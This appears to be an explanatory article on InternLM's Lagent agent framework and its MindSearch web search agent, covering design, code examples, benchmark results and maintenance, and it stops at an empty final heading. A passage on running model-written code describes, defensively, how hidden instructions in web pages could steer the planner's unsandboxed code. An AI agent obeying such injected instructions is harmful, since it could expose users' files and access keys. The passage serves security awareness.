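# Lagent and MindSearch: InternLM's agent framework and web search agent

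## What is Lagent, and how does it turn a language model into an agent?

Lagent is an open-source Python framework for building agents on language models. The InternLM team at Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed it since 2023. The laboratory's language models, also called InternLM, are free for anyone to download and run. InternLM's GitHub page lists Lagent with its tools for training, serving and evaluating the models. In July 2024, the laboratory and the University of Science and Technology of China released MindSearch, a web search system that runs on Lagent. Its agents split a question into parts, search for each part and write one answer.

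An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until it can answer. A language model by itself only produces text, so the surrounding program has to do things like open web pages and run calculations. The model requests these actions through tool calls, which are text in a fixed format specifying a search, code to run or another function. The program recognizes the format, runs the function and puts the result into the model's next input.

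ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a common way to arrange these steps. The model writes a thought, takes one action and reads the result before writing its next thought, so it can change course when a search finds nothing or a calculation fails.

A programmer can write a bare ReAct loop in about ten lines of Python. The work is in the surrounding tasks, such as recording the conversation, finding the tool call in the model's text, and running many conversations at once. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) defines an agent framework as reusable infrastructure for this work, and lists its parts as workflow orchestration, state management, tool integration and execution control. Lagent supplies much of the last three, but deliberately leaves most of the orchestration, meaning the order in which things happen, to the programmer.

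### Three designs since 2023

Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, dates the Lagent repository to August 20, 2023. Two months later, with version 0.1.2, InternLM (2023) offered three ready-made agents: ReAct, AutoGPT and ReWOO. AutoGPT follows a program of the same name in which a model repeatedly generates new tasks to reach a goal. In ReWOO, the model plans all its tool calls before the program runs any of them. This requires fewer calls to the model, but the model cannot revise the plan after a surprising result. The framework included a Python interpreter, Google search and a tool for calling other web services, and it worked with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and InternLM. The developers advertised that an agent could be built in 20 lines of code.

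In their ReWOO example for this version, the programmer gives the ReWOO class a model and two tools, one that searches Google and one that sends a question to the model itself. The programmer then asks which profession Nicholas Ray and Elia Kazan have in common, and the program prints "Film director." This is convenient as long as one of the ready-made agents suits the task.

Version 0.2 of InternLM's *Lagent* (2023) had one interface each for models, actions (its word for tools) and agents, according to its PyPI page. A programmer could switch from OpenAI's paid service to a model on a local machine without changing the rest of the program, or add a tool by extending a standard class. Agents took the same kind of input as models, so a programmer could replace a model with an agent in one step. On July 30, 2024, InternLM released version 0.2.3, which added MindSearch code to the framework.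 InternLM's release page lists version 0.2.4 on October 21, mostly with fixes to web search and support for more models.

The release candidates for version 0.5 introduced a different design. In the notes for the first one, part of InternLM's *Releases*, the developers name PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, as their inspiration. PyTorch users write a network as a Python class whose constructor creates the layers and whose `forward` method passes the input through them. Lagent 0.5 uses the same structure with agents in place of layers. An agent can contain other agents, and its `forward` method sets out which of them receives which message.

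### One message through an agent

In version 0.5, users, agents and tools all exchange `AgentMessage` objects. Each holds a text, the sender's name and some other fields, including `formatted`, which stores whatever a parser extracts from the text.

When a user asks an agent about yesterday's weather, Lagent first wraps the question in an `AgentMessage` with "user" as the sender. It then runs any hooks, which are small functions that the programmer can attach to an agent to inspect or change incoming and outgoing messages. Next it stores the message in the agent's memory, under a session number that keeps conversations separate.

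When `forward` begins, a component called the aggregator converts the stored messages and the agent's standing instructions into the list format of OpenAI's API, in which every message has a role. In the README's example aggregator, the agent's own earlier messages get the role "assistant" and everyone else's get the role "user". When there are several agents, each model therefore receives a conversation with itself on one side and all the other participants on the other. The example also puts a sample question and answer about the weather before the real messages, with the answer in decorative brackets. The model replies in the same brackets, with a forecast it made up because it had no weather tool.

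After the aggregator runs, Lagent calls the model, which returns text. If the programmer has supplied an output parser, it searches the text for a tool call and splits the text into a thought and an action. Lagent puts the result in the `formatted` field and leaves the original text unchanged. It then stores the reply in memory, runs the outgoing hooks on a copy, and returns that copy to the caller. Unlike incoming hooks, outgoing hooks therefore don't change the agent's memory, so the model receives its original reply on the next turn.

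Lagent's `ActionExecutor` component accepts an `AgentMessage` containing a tool's name and parameters, runs the tool, and returns the result as another `AgentMessage`. Because models and tools use the same message format, a program can pass messages between them without converting them by hand.

All storing and hooking happens outside `forward`, and the developers advise programmers to rewrite only `forward` to create a new kind of agent. In an example from the release notes, one agent drafts a translation, another criticizes it and a third improves it. The third agent needs the source text and the draft as well as the criticism. `Sequential`, a ready-made container added in the second release candidate, runs agents one after another but gives each agent only the previous one's output. The example therefore has its own `forward` method, with three lines and a return, that passes each agent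 the messages it needs as ordinary function arguments.

Lagent also borrows the `state_dict` method from PyTorch, where it collects the numerical weights of a network and all its layers. Lagent's version collects the memories of an agent and all the agents inside it, under labels such as `writer.memory`, so that a programmer can inspect them or save them to a file.

Lagent's API reference lists several variants of the basic agent. Asynchronous agents do not block the program while they wait for a model or a website, so one program can run many conversations at once. In one README example, a writing agent and a critic produce blog posts on five topics at the same time. The developers recommend the ordinary version for debugging and the asynchronous one for large jobs, but warn that an asynchronous agent also needs asynchronous models and tools. Streaming agents return text piece by piece as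 the model produces it, which chat windows need.

An agent can also run as a web service. An example script, *run agent services*, starts an agent with a 7-billion-parameter InternLM model on port 8090, sends it the message "hello", prints the reply and shuts the server down. A program can call a remote agent much as it would a local one. The developers see this as a way to spread agents over several machines while a single Python program controls them.

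### The ReAct loop on a small problem

The 0.5 notes print a complete ReAct agent. With simplified names, its central loop amounts to this:

```python
for turn in range(turn_limit):
    reply = ask_model(message)
    if is_final(reply):
        return reply
    message = run_tool(reply)
return message
```

InternLM's documentation has a suitable example, which asks for the value of z/(z·z̄ − 1) when z = −1 + √3i and its conjugate is z̄ = −1 − √3i. The problem can be solved by hand. Since z·z̄ = (−1)² + (√3)² = 4, the denominator is 3 and the answer is −1/3 + (√3/3)i.

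On InternLM's documentation page *Lagent*, the developers give this question to a ReAct agent that uses the model InternLM2.5-7B-Chat and two tools, a Python interpreter and Google search. They print only the question and the final answer, so the code between them below is an illustration.

Before the question arrives, the agent's instructions already contain a description of each tool and the format for calling it. In the built-in class, which the reference page Lagent's *react* documents, these instructions are in Chinese. They give the model one format for using a tool and another for answering when it knows the answer or needs no tool. On the first turn the model might write that it should calculate the value exactly, and then call the interpreter with this code:

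```python
from sympy import I, sqrt, conjugate, simplify
z = -1 + sqrt(3) * I
print(simplify(z / (z * conjugate(z) - 1)))
```

The reply is not a final answer, so the loop passes it to the interpreter, which runs the code and returns −1/3 + (√3/3)i. On the second turn, the model receives the question, its tool call and this result, and writes the answer in the final-answer format. The loop detects this format and stops.

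The documentation is weak evidence of what any particular model can do, because InternLM printed the same answer under an early InternLM chat model in October 2023, then under InternLM2, and later under InternLM2.5. The example is best read as a demonstration of the interface.

In another README example, the interpreter returns a wrong answer because the model's code is wrong. Marie is thinking of a multiple of 63 and Jay of a factor of 63, and they have the same number in mind. That number must be 63 or −63, and the task is to multiply the two possibilities, which gives −3969. The model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote code that divides −63 by −1 where it needed a negative number, so the interpreter returned 3969.0. The README doesn't mention the error. A tool call makes the arithmetic reliable, but the model still has to set the problem up correctly, and in a full loop it would also have to notice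 that the product should be negative.

If the model has not finished when the turns run out (the built-in class allows five by default), the loop as printed returns the latest message, which is the raw output of a tool. Anyone using the agent has to check for this.

How the program recognizes a final answer also matters. The agent in the release notes looks for the word "FinalAnswer" in the text, so it keeps running if the model omits the word and stops too soon if the model writes it early. The built-in class uses a stricter check, but it requires the model to produce valid JSON, a structured data format, every time. Lagent's *stream* module contains agents for InternLM's own models that use the tool-call format those models learned in training. One of them, `MathCoder`, solves mathematical problems in up to six turns, with a limit of 20 seconds on each run of its code.

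### Ordinary Python or a graph

In the 0.5 notes, InternLM argues that most agent frameworks either serve one kind of task or rely on low-code development, in which the user arranges prepared blocks in a fixed diagram or pipeline. The developers say the results are rigid and hard to debug. They write that agents began as a single loop of planning and acting and have since grown into programs with many loops and recursive functions. Python can already express these. If an agent is an ordinary Python program, a programmer can stop it at any line, print any variable and read a normal error message.

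LangGraph takes the other course. Its users describe a workflow as a graph, in which the nodes are steps and the edges determine which step comes next. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, it arose because the chains of an older framework, LangChain, coped badly with loops and with state that has to persist between steps. (They call LangGraph's graphs acyclic, which cannot be quite right, since a ReAct loop is itself a cycle and LangGraph allows cycles.)

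The Lagent developers rebuilt a LangGraph example in their own framework, which allows a direct comparison. One agent looks up China's GDP over five years, another draws a chart of it, and either can declare the job finished. In LangGraph, the handovers between them are edges of the graph. In Lagent, they are `while` and `if` statements inside `forward`. As long as the researcher's reply contains a tool call, the program runs the tool and asks the researcher again. If the reply contains "Final Answer", the program stops; otherwise it passes the reply to the agent that draws the chart. Anyone who knows Python can follow this without learning new concepts. *A Lightweight Modular Framework for Constructing Autonomous Agents* (2026) similarly argues that LangGraph's nodes, edges and state channels make it harder to learn, though the paper is presenting a competing framework, which is a reason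 to emphasize this difficulty.

The developers' argument applies less well to AutoGen, which does not depend on a fixed diagram. Wang and colleagues describe AutoGen as treating a task as a conversation among agents. Lagent's blog-writing example adapts one from AutoGen and turns the conversation into a loop, in which writer and critic take three turns each before the writer produces the last draft. The programmer decides who speaks next, and the decision is visible in the code.

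The developers acknowledge that they give up the "potential benefits" of graph-based and event-driven designs, but do not say what these are. For example, when a workflow is defined as a graph before it runs, software can draw it, check it for dead ends, find steps that could run in parallel and save its position after each step. Lagent's `state_dict` saves the messages agents have exchanged but not how far `forward` had got, so the programmer needs extra code to resume a long job at the right place after a crash. The programmer also has to write parallel work by hand, using Python's asynchronous functions.

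It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. The notes contain a promise of "compelling performance" but no measurements, and no comparison of how long people take to build or debug the same agent in two frameworks. Lagent is not among the ten frameworks that Wang and colleagues studied, but their survey of 8,710 developer discussions suggests that ending a task properly is a common source of trouble. Such problems, including endless loops, made up 25.6% of the difficulties they classified. Lagent's turn limit prevents an endless loop, but does not ensure that the agent has an answer when it stops.

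### Maintenance

Lagent is close to dormant. On November 12, 2026, the default version of InternLM's package on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install software, was still 0.2.4, released in October 2024. The newest entry in InternLM's release notes is 0.5.0rc3, a release candidate that added support for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 models. Python's installer skips release candidates by default, so the usual command installs the older design, which lacks `AgentMessage` and the other parts of the 0.5 architecture. Users can get the newer design by installing from the source code.

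Older Lagent examples do not mix well with version 0.5 code. In the older examples, a ReAct agent takes an `action_executor` and answers through a `chat` method, whereas the 0.5 class takes a list of actions and the programmer calls the agent directly. InternLM's model documentation still shows the older form. The English reference, InternLM's *lagent.agents*, also lists the older set of agents, while the Chinese reference covers the new design.

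Some work on Lagent continued after the last numbered release. The Chinese reference has a module, Lagent's *fc_agent*, that the release notes never mention. It contains an agent for the function-call format that many recent models use, and a companion that can cut the middle out of long tool results before they fill up the model's input. Activity has since faded. In October 2026, beam's *Is InternLM/lagent still actively maintained?* (2026) put the last commit at April 20 and classified the project as "dying". Beam computes that label automatically and says it applies it aggressively, and the repository still had 2,282 stars on GitHub. But six months without a commit is a long time for software that depends on search services and model interfaces that keep changing, so anyone who builds on Lagent now should expect to make repairs themselves.

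## How does MindSearch answer a question?

InternLM built MindSearch for questions that take more than one web search. The simplest way to connect a language model to the web is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program runs a search, puts the results into the model's input and asks for an answer. *MindSearch* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) gives three reasons this works badly for complex questions. A single search rarely covers everything the user asked. The useful facts are scattered across many pages, among a lot of irrelevant text. And if the program adds more pages to compensate, they soon exceed the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once.

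MindSearch divides the work between two kinds of agent. WebPlanner splits the question into sub-questions and writes the final answer. WebSearcher searches the web for one sub-question and returns a summary. Each question has one planner and usually several searchers.

### The planner and its graph

Chen and colleagues first tried simply prompting a model to plan the whole search, with poor results. The models had trouble breaking up complex questions and working out which parts depended on which, so their search queries stayed too broad. WebPlanner therefore builds its plan as a search graph. For a question Q, the graph is

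G(Q) = (V, E)

where V is a set of nodes and E a set of edges, or arrows between nodes. The start node holds the user's question and the end node stands for the final answer. Every other node is a sub-question with its own web search. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The graph has no cycles, so a sub-question can never depend on its own answer.

The planner builds this graph by writing Python, since language models are good at writing code. This is an extension of CodeAct, a variant of ReAct in which the model acts by writing code that calls its tools. The planner's instructions describe a Python class, `WebSearchGraph`, with these main functions:

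- `add_root_node` stores the user's question as the start node.
- `add_node` adds a sub-question and starts a search for it.
- `add_edge` draws an arrow between two nodes.
- `add_response_node` adds the end node once the planner has enough information.

A further function, `node`, retrieves the information stored under a node, including its search result.

On each turn, the planner receives the whole conversation so far, including its earlier code and all the search results. It writes a thought and one block of code, which Python runs. Its instructions require each node to contain a single question about one person, event, object, place or point in time, so comparing A, B and C requires a separate search for each. The planner must not invent results or repeat a question, and it must add the end node in a separate turn so that it cannot finish while searches are still running.

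Working in turns also lets MindSearch run searches in parallel. When the planner writes a block of code, it has results only from earlier turns. The sub-questions it adds can use those results but not each other's, so the program can search for all of them at once. A turn then takes about as long as its slowest search. Two 20-second searches take about 20 seconds together instead of 40, but one slow website can delay the whole turn.

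The graphs tend to be shallow. On test questions that nominally required four linked facts, GPT-4o's graphs had an average depth of 1.6. Chen and colleagues explain that the planner often resolves several sub-questions in one turn and that some questions have shortcuts.

The published code enforces less than the formal description suggests. In InternLM's demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and demos, `add_node` starts a searcher as soon as Python runs it, without waiting for the nodes the new one depends on, and `add_edge` doesn't check for cycles. The searches run in the right order only if the planner follows its instructions. If it adds a dependent sub-question one turn too early, the search starts without the answer it needs. The edges largely record the plan, which the interface can draw for the user.

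### The searcher's four steps

WebSearcher first rewrites its sub-question as several similar queries, because different wordings bring up different pages. It sends these to a search engine, which returns a list of addresses, titles and short summaries for each query. The program merges the lists by address so that each page appears only once. The model then chooses the most promising pages from their titles and summaries, and the program loads only those in full. The model reads them and answers the sub-question, with a numbered reference for each key point.

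The Chinese tutorial *mindsearch run 本地服务* ("running MindSearch as a local service") shows the tool calls behind these steps. Its author rewrote the prompts to extract facts about skin diseases. In the example given to the model, the searcher sends two queries about psoriasis in one `search` call. It skips page 0, which mentions the disease but lacks the needed details, and requests pages 3 and 13 with a `select` call. The prompts determine much of what the agents do, so the author could turn MindSearch into a dermatology tool largely by editing them.

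Choosing pages this way keeps most of the irrelevant text out of the model's input. But the model has to choose based on a title and a few lines. If a page contains the needed fact but has an unhelpful summary, the searcher probably won't open it.

### What each agent receives

The planner receives the searchers' answers, not the web pages. A question that requires reading dozens of pages therefore adds only a few summaries to the planner's input. Each searcher starts with an empty conversation and reads only the pages for its sub-question.

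Chen and colleagues found that a searcher given only its sub-question could miss useful information because it lacked the user's overall goal and other searchers' findings. They therefore add the user's original question and the answer from the parent node, which is the node with an arrow leading to the searcher's own. The prompt files put the original question under the heading "Final Problem", the sub-question under "Current Problem" and the parent's question and answer under "Historical Problem".

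In the Hugging Face code, a new node does not seem to receive its parent's answer. To find the node's parents, `add_node` compares the node's name with the entries in the list of edges. Each entry is a record that contains a name and other data, so the comparison always fails. Even a correct comparison would usually find nothing, because the example in the prompt adds nodes before edges. The planner can compensate by writing the earlier findings into the new sub-question. It is unclear whether the code used for the paper's experiments had the same fault.

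Dividing the context also means that the planner has only summaries and can't check them against the pages. If a searcher misreads a page, the mistake can reach the final answer with a reference attached, which makes the mistake look more reliable than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly evaluate the quality of the references.

### A question with three searches

The following example is an illustration and not output from MindSearch. It uses the functions as the prompt describes them. Suppose a user asks which monument the engineer behind the Eiffel Tower and the sculptor of the Lion of Belfort both worked on. The planner needs to identify two people, and neither search depends on the other, so it can start both in the first turn:

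```python
graph = WebSearchGraph()
graph.add_root_node(
    node_content="Which monument did the engineer behind the Eiffel "
                 "Tower and the sculptor of the Lion of Belfort "
                 "both work on?",
    node_name="root")
graph.add_node(
    node_name="engineer",
    node_content="Whose engineering company built the Eiffel Tower?")
graph.add_node(
    node_name="sculptor",
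    node_content="Who sculpted the Lion of Belfort?")
graph.add_edge(start_node="root", end_node="engineer")
graph.add_edge(start_node="root", end_node="sculptor")
graph.node("engineer"), graph.node("sculptor")
```

Two searchers now work at the same time. The one for `sculptor` might search for "Lion of Belfort sculptor" and "who made the Belfort lion", open two of the pages it finds and return the name Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi. The other returns the name Gustave Eiffel. In the demo code, the program waits for both searchers, finds the names inside `graph.node(...)` in the last line and gives the planner the results stored under those names.

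The third search needs both answers, so the planner could not have written it earlier:

```python
graph.add_node(
    node_name="monument",
    node_content="Which monument did Gustave Eiffel and "
                 "Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi both work on?")
graph.add_edge(start_node="engineer", end_node="monument")
graph.add_edge(start_node="sculptor", end_node="monument")
graph.node("monument")
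```

The sub-question contains both names, so this searcher can do its job even if the parents' answers never reach it. It reports that Bartholdi designed the Statue of Liberty and that Eiffel designed its inner frame. The planner now has enough information and closes the graph:

```python
graph.add_response_node(node_name="response")
graph.add_edge(start_node="monument", end_node="response")
graph.node("response")
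```

The end node does not contain an answer. It marks the search as complete, and in its last turn the planner writes the answer as ordinary text, using the collected questions and answers. The finished graph has

V = {root, engineer, sculptor, monument, response}

E = {(root, engineer), (root, sculptor), (engineer, monument), (sculptor, monument), (monument, response)}

For this question, a ReAct agent that searches once per turn would need three rounds, and MindSearch needs two. The difference grows with the number of independent parts in the question. If every search depends on the previous answer, MindSearch needs as many rounds as the ReAct agent.

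### When something goes wrong

Chen and colleagues describe three cases in which MindSearch recovered from a problem. In the first, the planner used a wrong node name in its code. Python stopped with an error, the program returned the error message to the planner, and the planner corrected the name on the next turn. Because plans are written as code, the interpreter catches some mistakes automatically, but not all. For example, the Hugging Face code raises an error if an arrow starts at a node that doesn't exist, but not if it ends at one.

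The second case involved the number of corner kicks in the Euro 2020 football final. The first searcher reported that it had found nothing, so the planner issued a broader query about the final, and the next searcher found the number in Wikipedia pages. Chen and colleagues say they restrict searchers to returning either relevant information or a statement that they found none. However, the searcher prompt in their appendix contains no such restriction and includes an instruction to give a "detailed and complete reply", which could encourage a model to guess when it finds nothing.

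In the third case, MindSearch couldn't access the information. It can't click buttons, fill in forms or interpret images, so it can't get facts that a website shows only after such a step. After several failed attempts, the planner ended the search by adding the end node, which prevented an endless loop. Chen and colleagues also limited the number of turns to ten in their experiments.

These cases are selected examples, and the paper does not report how often recovery succeeds. In the first two, an error message or an empty result alerted the planner to the problem. A searcher that confidently returns a wrong answer produces no such signal. The planner might notice if the answer contradicts another one, but MindSearch has no separate step for checking answers.

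### Release and later history

InternLM created the public repository on July 28, 2024, under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and change the code, including commercially. A user's copy of the repository, GitHub's *MindSearch*, preserves an early README in which InternLM described a framework "with Perplexity.ai Pro performance". Perplexity is a commercial search service that answers questions in prose with references, and Pro is its paid version. InternLM supported this claim with a comparison, done before July 7, 2024, in which five people judged answers to 100 questions. The later README in Ecosyste.ms' *MindSearch* entry omits this claim, although the repository's one-line description still likens the system to Perplexity Pro.

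Both versions of the README document two models, InternLM2.5-7B-Chat on the user's own server and GPT-4 through OpenAI. InternLM2.5-7B-Chat works better in Chinese than in English. To use another model, the user has to edit a configuration file. InternLM wrote in the early README that it had optimized its own models for MindSearch and had not specifically tested other open models, though the 2025 paper includes tests of three.

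MindSearch originally let users choose between DuckDuckGo, Bing, Brave and Google, and InternLM later added Tencent. DuckDuckGo requires no access key, so someone with suitable hardware can run the whole system without paying for a model or a search service. MindSearch has three web interfaces and a terminal version. InternLM advertised that users can inspect every step of the search, which is an advantage over a service that shows only its answer and a list of links.

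On November 5, 2024, InternLM announced that it had rebuilt MindSearch's agents on Lagent 0.5 to handle simultaneous tasks better. It also put MindSearch on its public chat site and changed the interface to show parallel searches. The rebuilt code uses `AgentMessage` and `state_dict`, so it depends on a release candidate of Lagent.

Development seems to have stopped soon afterwards. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the repository, in spring 2025, the latest change was from January 8 of that year and 47 issues were open. InternLM had not archived the project, which would have marked it as closed. RepoMind's undated page *InternLM / MindSearch* lists 54 issues and 6,768 stars, both higher than Ecosyste.ms's counts, so people continued to find the project and report problems.

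### Running code that a model wrote

To answer each question, MindSearch runs Python code that a language model has just written. The planner's prompt describes a "Jupyter environment", a common workspace for running code piece by piece, but the Hugging Face version passes the code to Python's `exec` function, which runs it inside the server's own process. Nothing in that part of the program restricts the code to the graph functions. It could also read files, open network connections or use the access keys that users store in environment variables, following the README's instructions. The code also has no time limit, unlike in Lagent's `MathCoder`.

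Neither README documents a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. The early repository included a Dockerfile, a recipe for running a program in a container isolated from the rest of the machine, but the installation instructions don't use it and start the server directly. A container would protect the user's other files, but the planner's code could still access any keys inside it.

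Malicious web pages are probably a greater danger than mistakes by the model. The planner's input includes summaries of web pages, and a page could contain hidden instructions meant to influence the code the planner writes. The searcher's summary might filter these out, but it is not designed as a security measure. It is therefore safer to run MindSearch in a container or on a separate machine, away from private files, and to give it access keys with low spending limits.

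## Does the evidence show that MindSearch matched Perplexity?

In mid-2024, a small panel preferred MindSearch's answers to Perplexity's, especially for their breadth. The evidence does not show that MindSearch's answers were as accurate. When an outside team ran both systems on the same language models, Perplexity answered more questions correctly and took about a third of the time.

### The human comparison

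Chen and colleagues chose 100 questions and collected answers to each from MindSearch (using InternLM2.5-7B), Perplexity Pro and ChatGPT with web search. Five judges picked the best answer separately for factuality, depth and breadth, and the majority decided each result. The judges saw the answers in random order, labeled "model1", "model2" and "model3". This was a sensible precaution, but it couldn't hide differences in citation style. In the sample answers that accompany the paper, MindSearch's references are in double brackets, Perplexity's are in single brackets, and ChatGPT's answer has none.

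The published accounts of the result differ on factuality. In the 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues wrote that MindSearch was no better than its rivals on factuality. In the version for ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, they report 70% for factuality and 83% for breadth. According to the figure's caption, MindSearch leads by a large margin on all three criteria. If 70% is the share of questions on which the judges chose MindSearch's answer, the win is clear, because choosing at random would give 33% and the sampling error on 100 questions is only about 5 points. The preprint's statement would then be wrong, because the same votes cannot support both accounts.

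Even if the 70% figure were reliable, it would only measure which answer looked most factual to the judges, who chose one answer per criterion and did not have to check each statement against a source.

For example, one of the sample questions is about Chang'e-6, the Chinese mission that brought back samples from the far side of the Moon. The user asks what the technical challenges were, how China overcame them, how the mission compares with Apollo 11 and what it contributed to space exploration. MindSearch's answer runs to roughly 800 words and covers all of this. The other two answers are less than half as long and never mention Apollo 11, so MindSearch deserved to win on breadth.

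Its answer also makes a serious error under "Power Supply", where it credits the mission with LunaGrid, a service that supposedly keeps equipment on the lunar surface running for years. LunaGrid is a power network that an American company, Astrobotic, plans to build on the Moon, and it had nothing to do with Chang'e-6. The answer cites two references for this claim. It also describes the landing in the future tense, probably because a searcher copied the description from an article written before the launch.

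Perplexity's answer also contains an error. It names the relay satellite as Tianhe, which is the core module of China's space station. The other two answers correctly name it as Queqiao-2. ChatGPT's answer is the shortest of the three and has no comparable mistake. One example can't establish how often each system was wrong, but a judge who knew little about spaceflight could easily have missed both errors and rewarded the longest answer.

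### Scores on multi-hop questions

Chen and colleagues also tested MindSearch on three sets of multi-hop questions, which require several facts to be found and combined. The sets are HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Perplexity was not part of this test, so the scores bear on whether MindSearch's design helps, and not on the claim about Perplexity. The averages were:

| Model | No search | ReAct | MindSearch |
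|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 28.9 | 42.9 | 49.2 |

MindSearch beat ReAct by 4.7 points with GPT-4o and by 6.3 with InternLM2.5-7B. But GPT-4o answered more than half the questions correctly without searching, which was better than InternLM2.5-7B did with MindSearch. The question sets date from 2018 to 2022, and a large model has probably learned many of the answers in training. On MuSiQue's hardest questions, which need four facts, GPT-4o scored lower with search (14.6) than without it (20.0).

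A more detailed comparison on HotpotQA, using InternLM2.5-7B, also tested CodeAct, self-ask and Searchain. In self-ask, the model asks itself follow-up questions. In Searchain, it writes a whole chain of queries and rewrites the chain after each step.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69 | 56 | 49 | 58.0 |
| self-ask | 67 | 59 | 49 | 58.3 |
| CodeAct | 70 | 63 | 51 | 61.3 |
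| Searchain | 70 | 61 | 54 | 61.6 |
| MindSearch | 69 | 66 | 57 | 64.0 |

MindSearch had no advantage on easy questions. Its lead came from the medium and hard ones, as one would expect of a system that breaks questions into parts.

The scores for each level are all whole numbers, which suggests that there were 100 questions per level. This is an inference, but it allows a rough estimate of the sampling error. With 300 questions and a score of 64%, the standard error is

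√(0.64 × 0.36 / 300) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. MindSearch would have answered 192 questions correctly, CodeAct 184 and ReAct 174. A lead of 18 questions over ReAct is fairly good evidence of a real difference, especially if all the methods answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. A lead of eight over CodeAct could easily be luck. Since CodeAct also lets the model act by writing code, those eight questions are roughly what the search graph adds, and the graph is the main new idea in MindSearch.

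Chen and colleagues then removed parts of WebSearcher one at a time and left the planner unchanged. The average score fell from 64.0 to 58.0 without page selection, to 60.6 without multiple queries, and to 63.3 without the context from earlier steps. They call multiple queries the most influential part, but removing page selection lowered the score more and eliminated the lead over ReAct. If there were 300 questions, these two results differ by about eight answers, so it is uncertain which part matters more.

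Removing the earlier context would have reduced the number of correct answers by only two. The context may matter little on short questions like these. Or the code for the experiments may have had the same fault as the Hugging Face version, in which a parent's answer doesn't seem to reach the next searcher. That would have left less context to remove.

### How much searching did it do?

The planner's graphs were even shallower for simpler MuSiQue questions than for four-fact ones, with an average depth of 1.1 for two facts and 1.2 for three. If a depth of 1 means one round of searches, then GPT-4o answered most two-step questions in a single round. Parallel searching can't fully explain this, because the second step of a MuSiQue question normally depends on the answer to the first. Some questions have shortcuts, and GPT-4o may also have known the first fact already and searched only for the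 second. Either way, these questions barely tested how well the graph handles long chains of dependent searches.

MindSearch used slightly fewer queries than ReAct, an average of 3.2 per question against 3.5. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better planning and say that ReAct often repeated searches for the same keywords. The 3.2 figure seems too low, because WebSearcher rewrites every sub-question as several queries. It is probably the number of sub-questions, in which case MindSearch may have sent more queries to the search engine than ReAct did.

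Chen and colleagues also compared both methods with a single search per question. The single search was fastest and did acceptably on easy questions. They concede that it is enough for much everyday use, and suggest that this may be why most AI search engines work that way. For many of the questions people ask Perplexity, MindSearch's extra steps would therefore add time but little benefit.

### The speed claim

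Chen and colleagues claim in the paper's abstract that MindSearch can gather information from more than 300 web pages in three minutes, and that this is equivalent to three hours of human effort.

In one test, five people shared ten complex research questions, searched the web and wrote a detailed answer to each. They needed 19 hours and 17 minutes in total, and MindSearch needed 23 minutes, so it was about 50 times as fast.

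The people were doing a larger job, however. Chen and colleagues timed one person on one question in more detail. This person spent 47 minutes reading more than 100 pages and another 74 minutes writing about 3,000 words, while MindSearch's Chang'e-6 answer is less than a third of that length. Even so, reading alone took the person about 20 times as long as MindSearch's average of 2.3 minutes for an entire answer. But nobody graded the two sets of answers against each other, and the measured times don't include the time someone would need to check MindSearch's answers for errors like LunaGrid.

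### Independent tests

The most direct outside evidence comes from a finance study, *An Agent Framework for Real-Time Financial Information Searching with Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It tested MindSearch and Perplexity Pro on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about events between June and October 2024. Language models produced many of the questions, and finance experts checked them. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

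| Language model | No search | MindSearch | Perplexity Pro | Seconds per answer (MindSearch) | Seconds per answer (Perplexity Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 19.1 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38.1% | 53.1% | 61.5% | 14.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.6% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 17.9 | 5.9 |

Perplexity led by about 8 points with the first two models, far more than the 1.3-point uncertainty that Li and colleagues report for each score. With Claude, it led by 3 points, some of which could be chance.

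Li and colleagues were promoting their own system, FinSearch, which scored 76.2% with GPT-4o and had access to financial data that the others lacked. They had an interest in making both rivals look weak, but no obvious reason to favor Perplexity over MindSearch. A better reason for caution is that they misdescribed MindSearch. They said its sub-questions stay fixed once the planner has written them, but the planner adds new ones after each round of results, which raises some doubt about how well they understood the system they were running. Multiple-choice questions also give no credit for the long, broad answers that the judges in 2024 liked.

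MindSearch did much worse on questions about information deep inside official websites. *WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced 680 questions in Chinese and English whose answers lie several clicks below a site's home page. MindSearch got 11.3% right. A simple program that gave the top ten Google results to the model Qwen-Plus got 20.7%, and five commercial search assistants, not including Perplexity, got between 16.8% and 40.7%. MindSearch did only slightly better than two strong models with no web access, which got 8.1% and 9.9%.

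MindSearch can't click through a site, which explains a low score, but it lost to a simple program that can't click either. The gap was widest on the easiest questions that need only one page, where MindSearch scored 15.0% and the simple program 37.5%. On medium and hard questions that combine two pages, the gap shrank to about 2 points. Dividing a question into parts may therefore have helped when the answer required more than one page. Wu and colleagues do not state which language model they used for MindSearch, and a weak one could account for part of the result.

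The choice of model makes a large difference in such systems. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Level-Navi Agent*, built an agent similar to MindSearch, with a planner and parallel searchers, and tried 14 models in it on 481 Chinese questions. They did not test MindSearch itself. A language model graded the answers for correctness from 0 to 1. With three examples in the prompt, InternLM2.5-7B scored 0.47 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.80. With the larger model, the agent did about as well as the commercial assistants Kimi, Doubao and GPT-4o on a sample of 100 questions. An open system with this design can apparently match commercial products, but this one needed a model ten times the size of the one in MindSearch's human comparison.

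### What a win in 2024 means now

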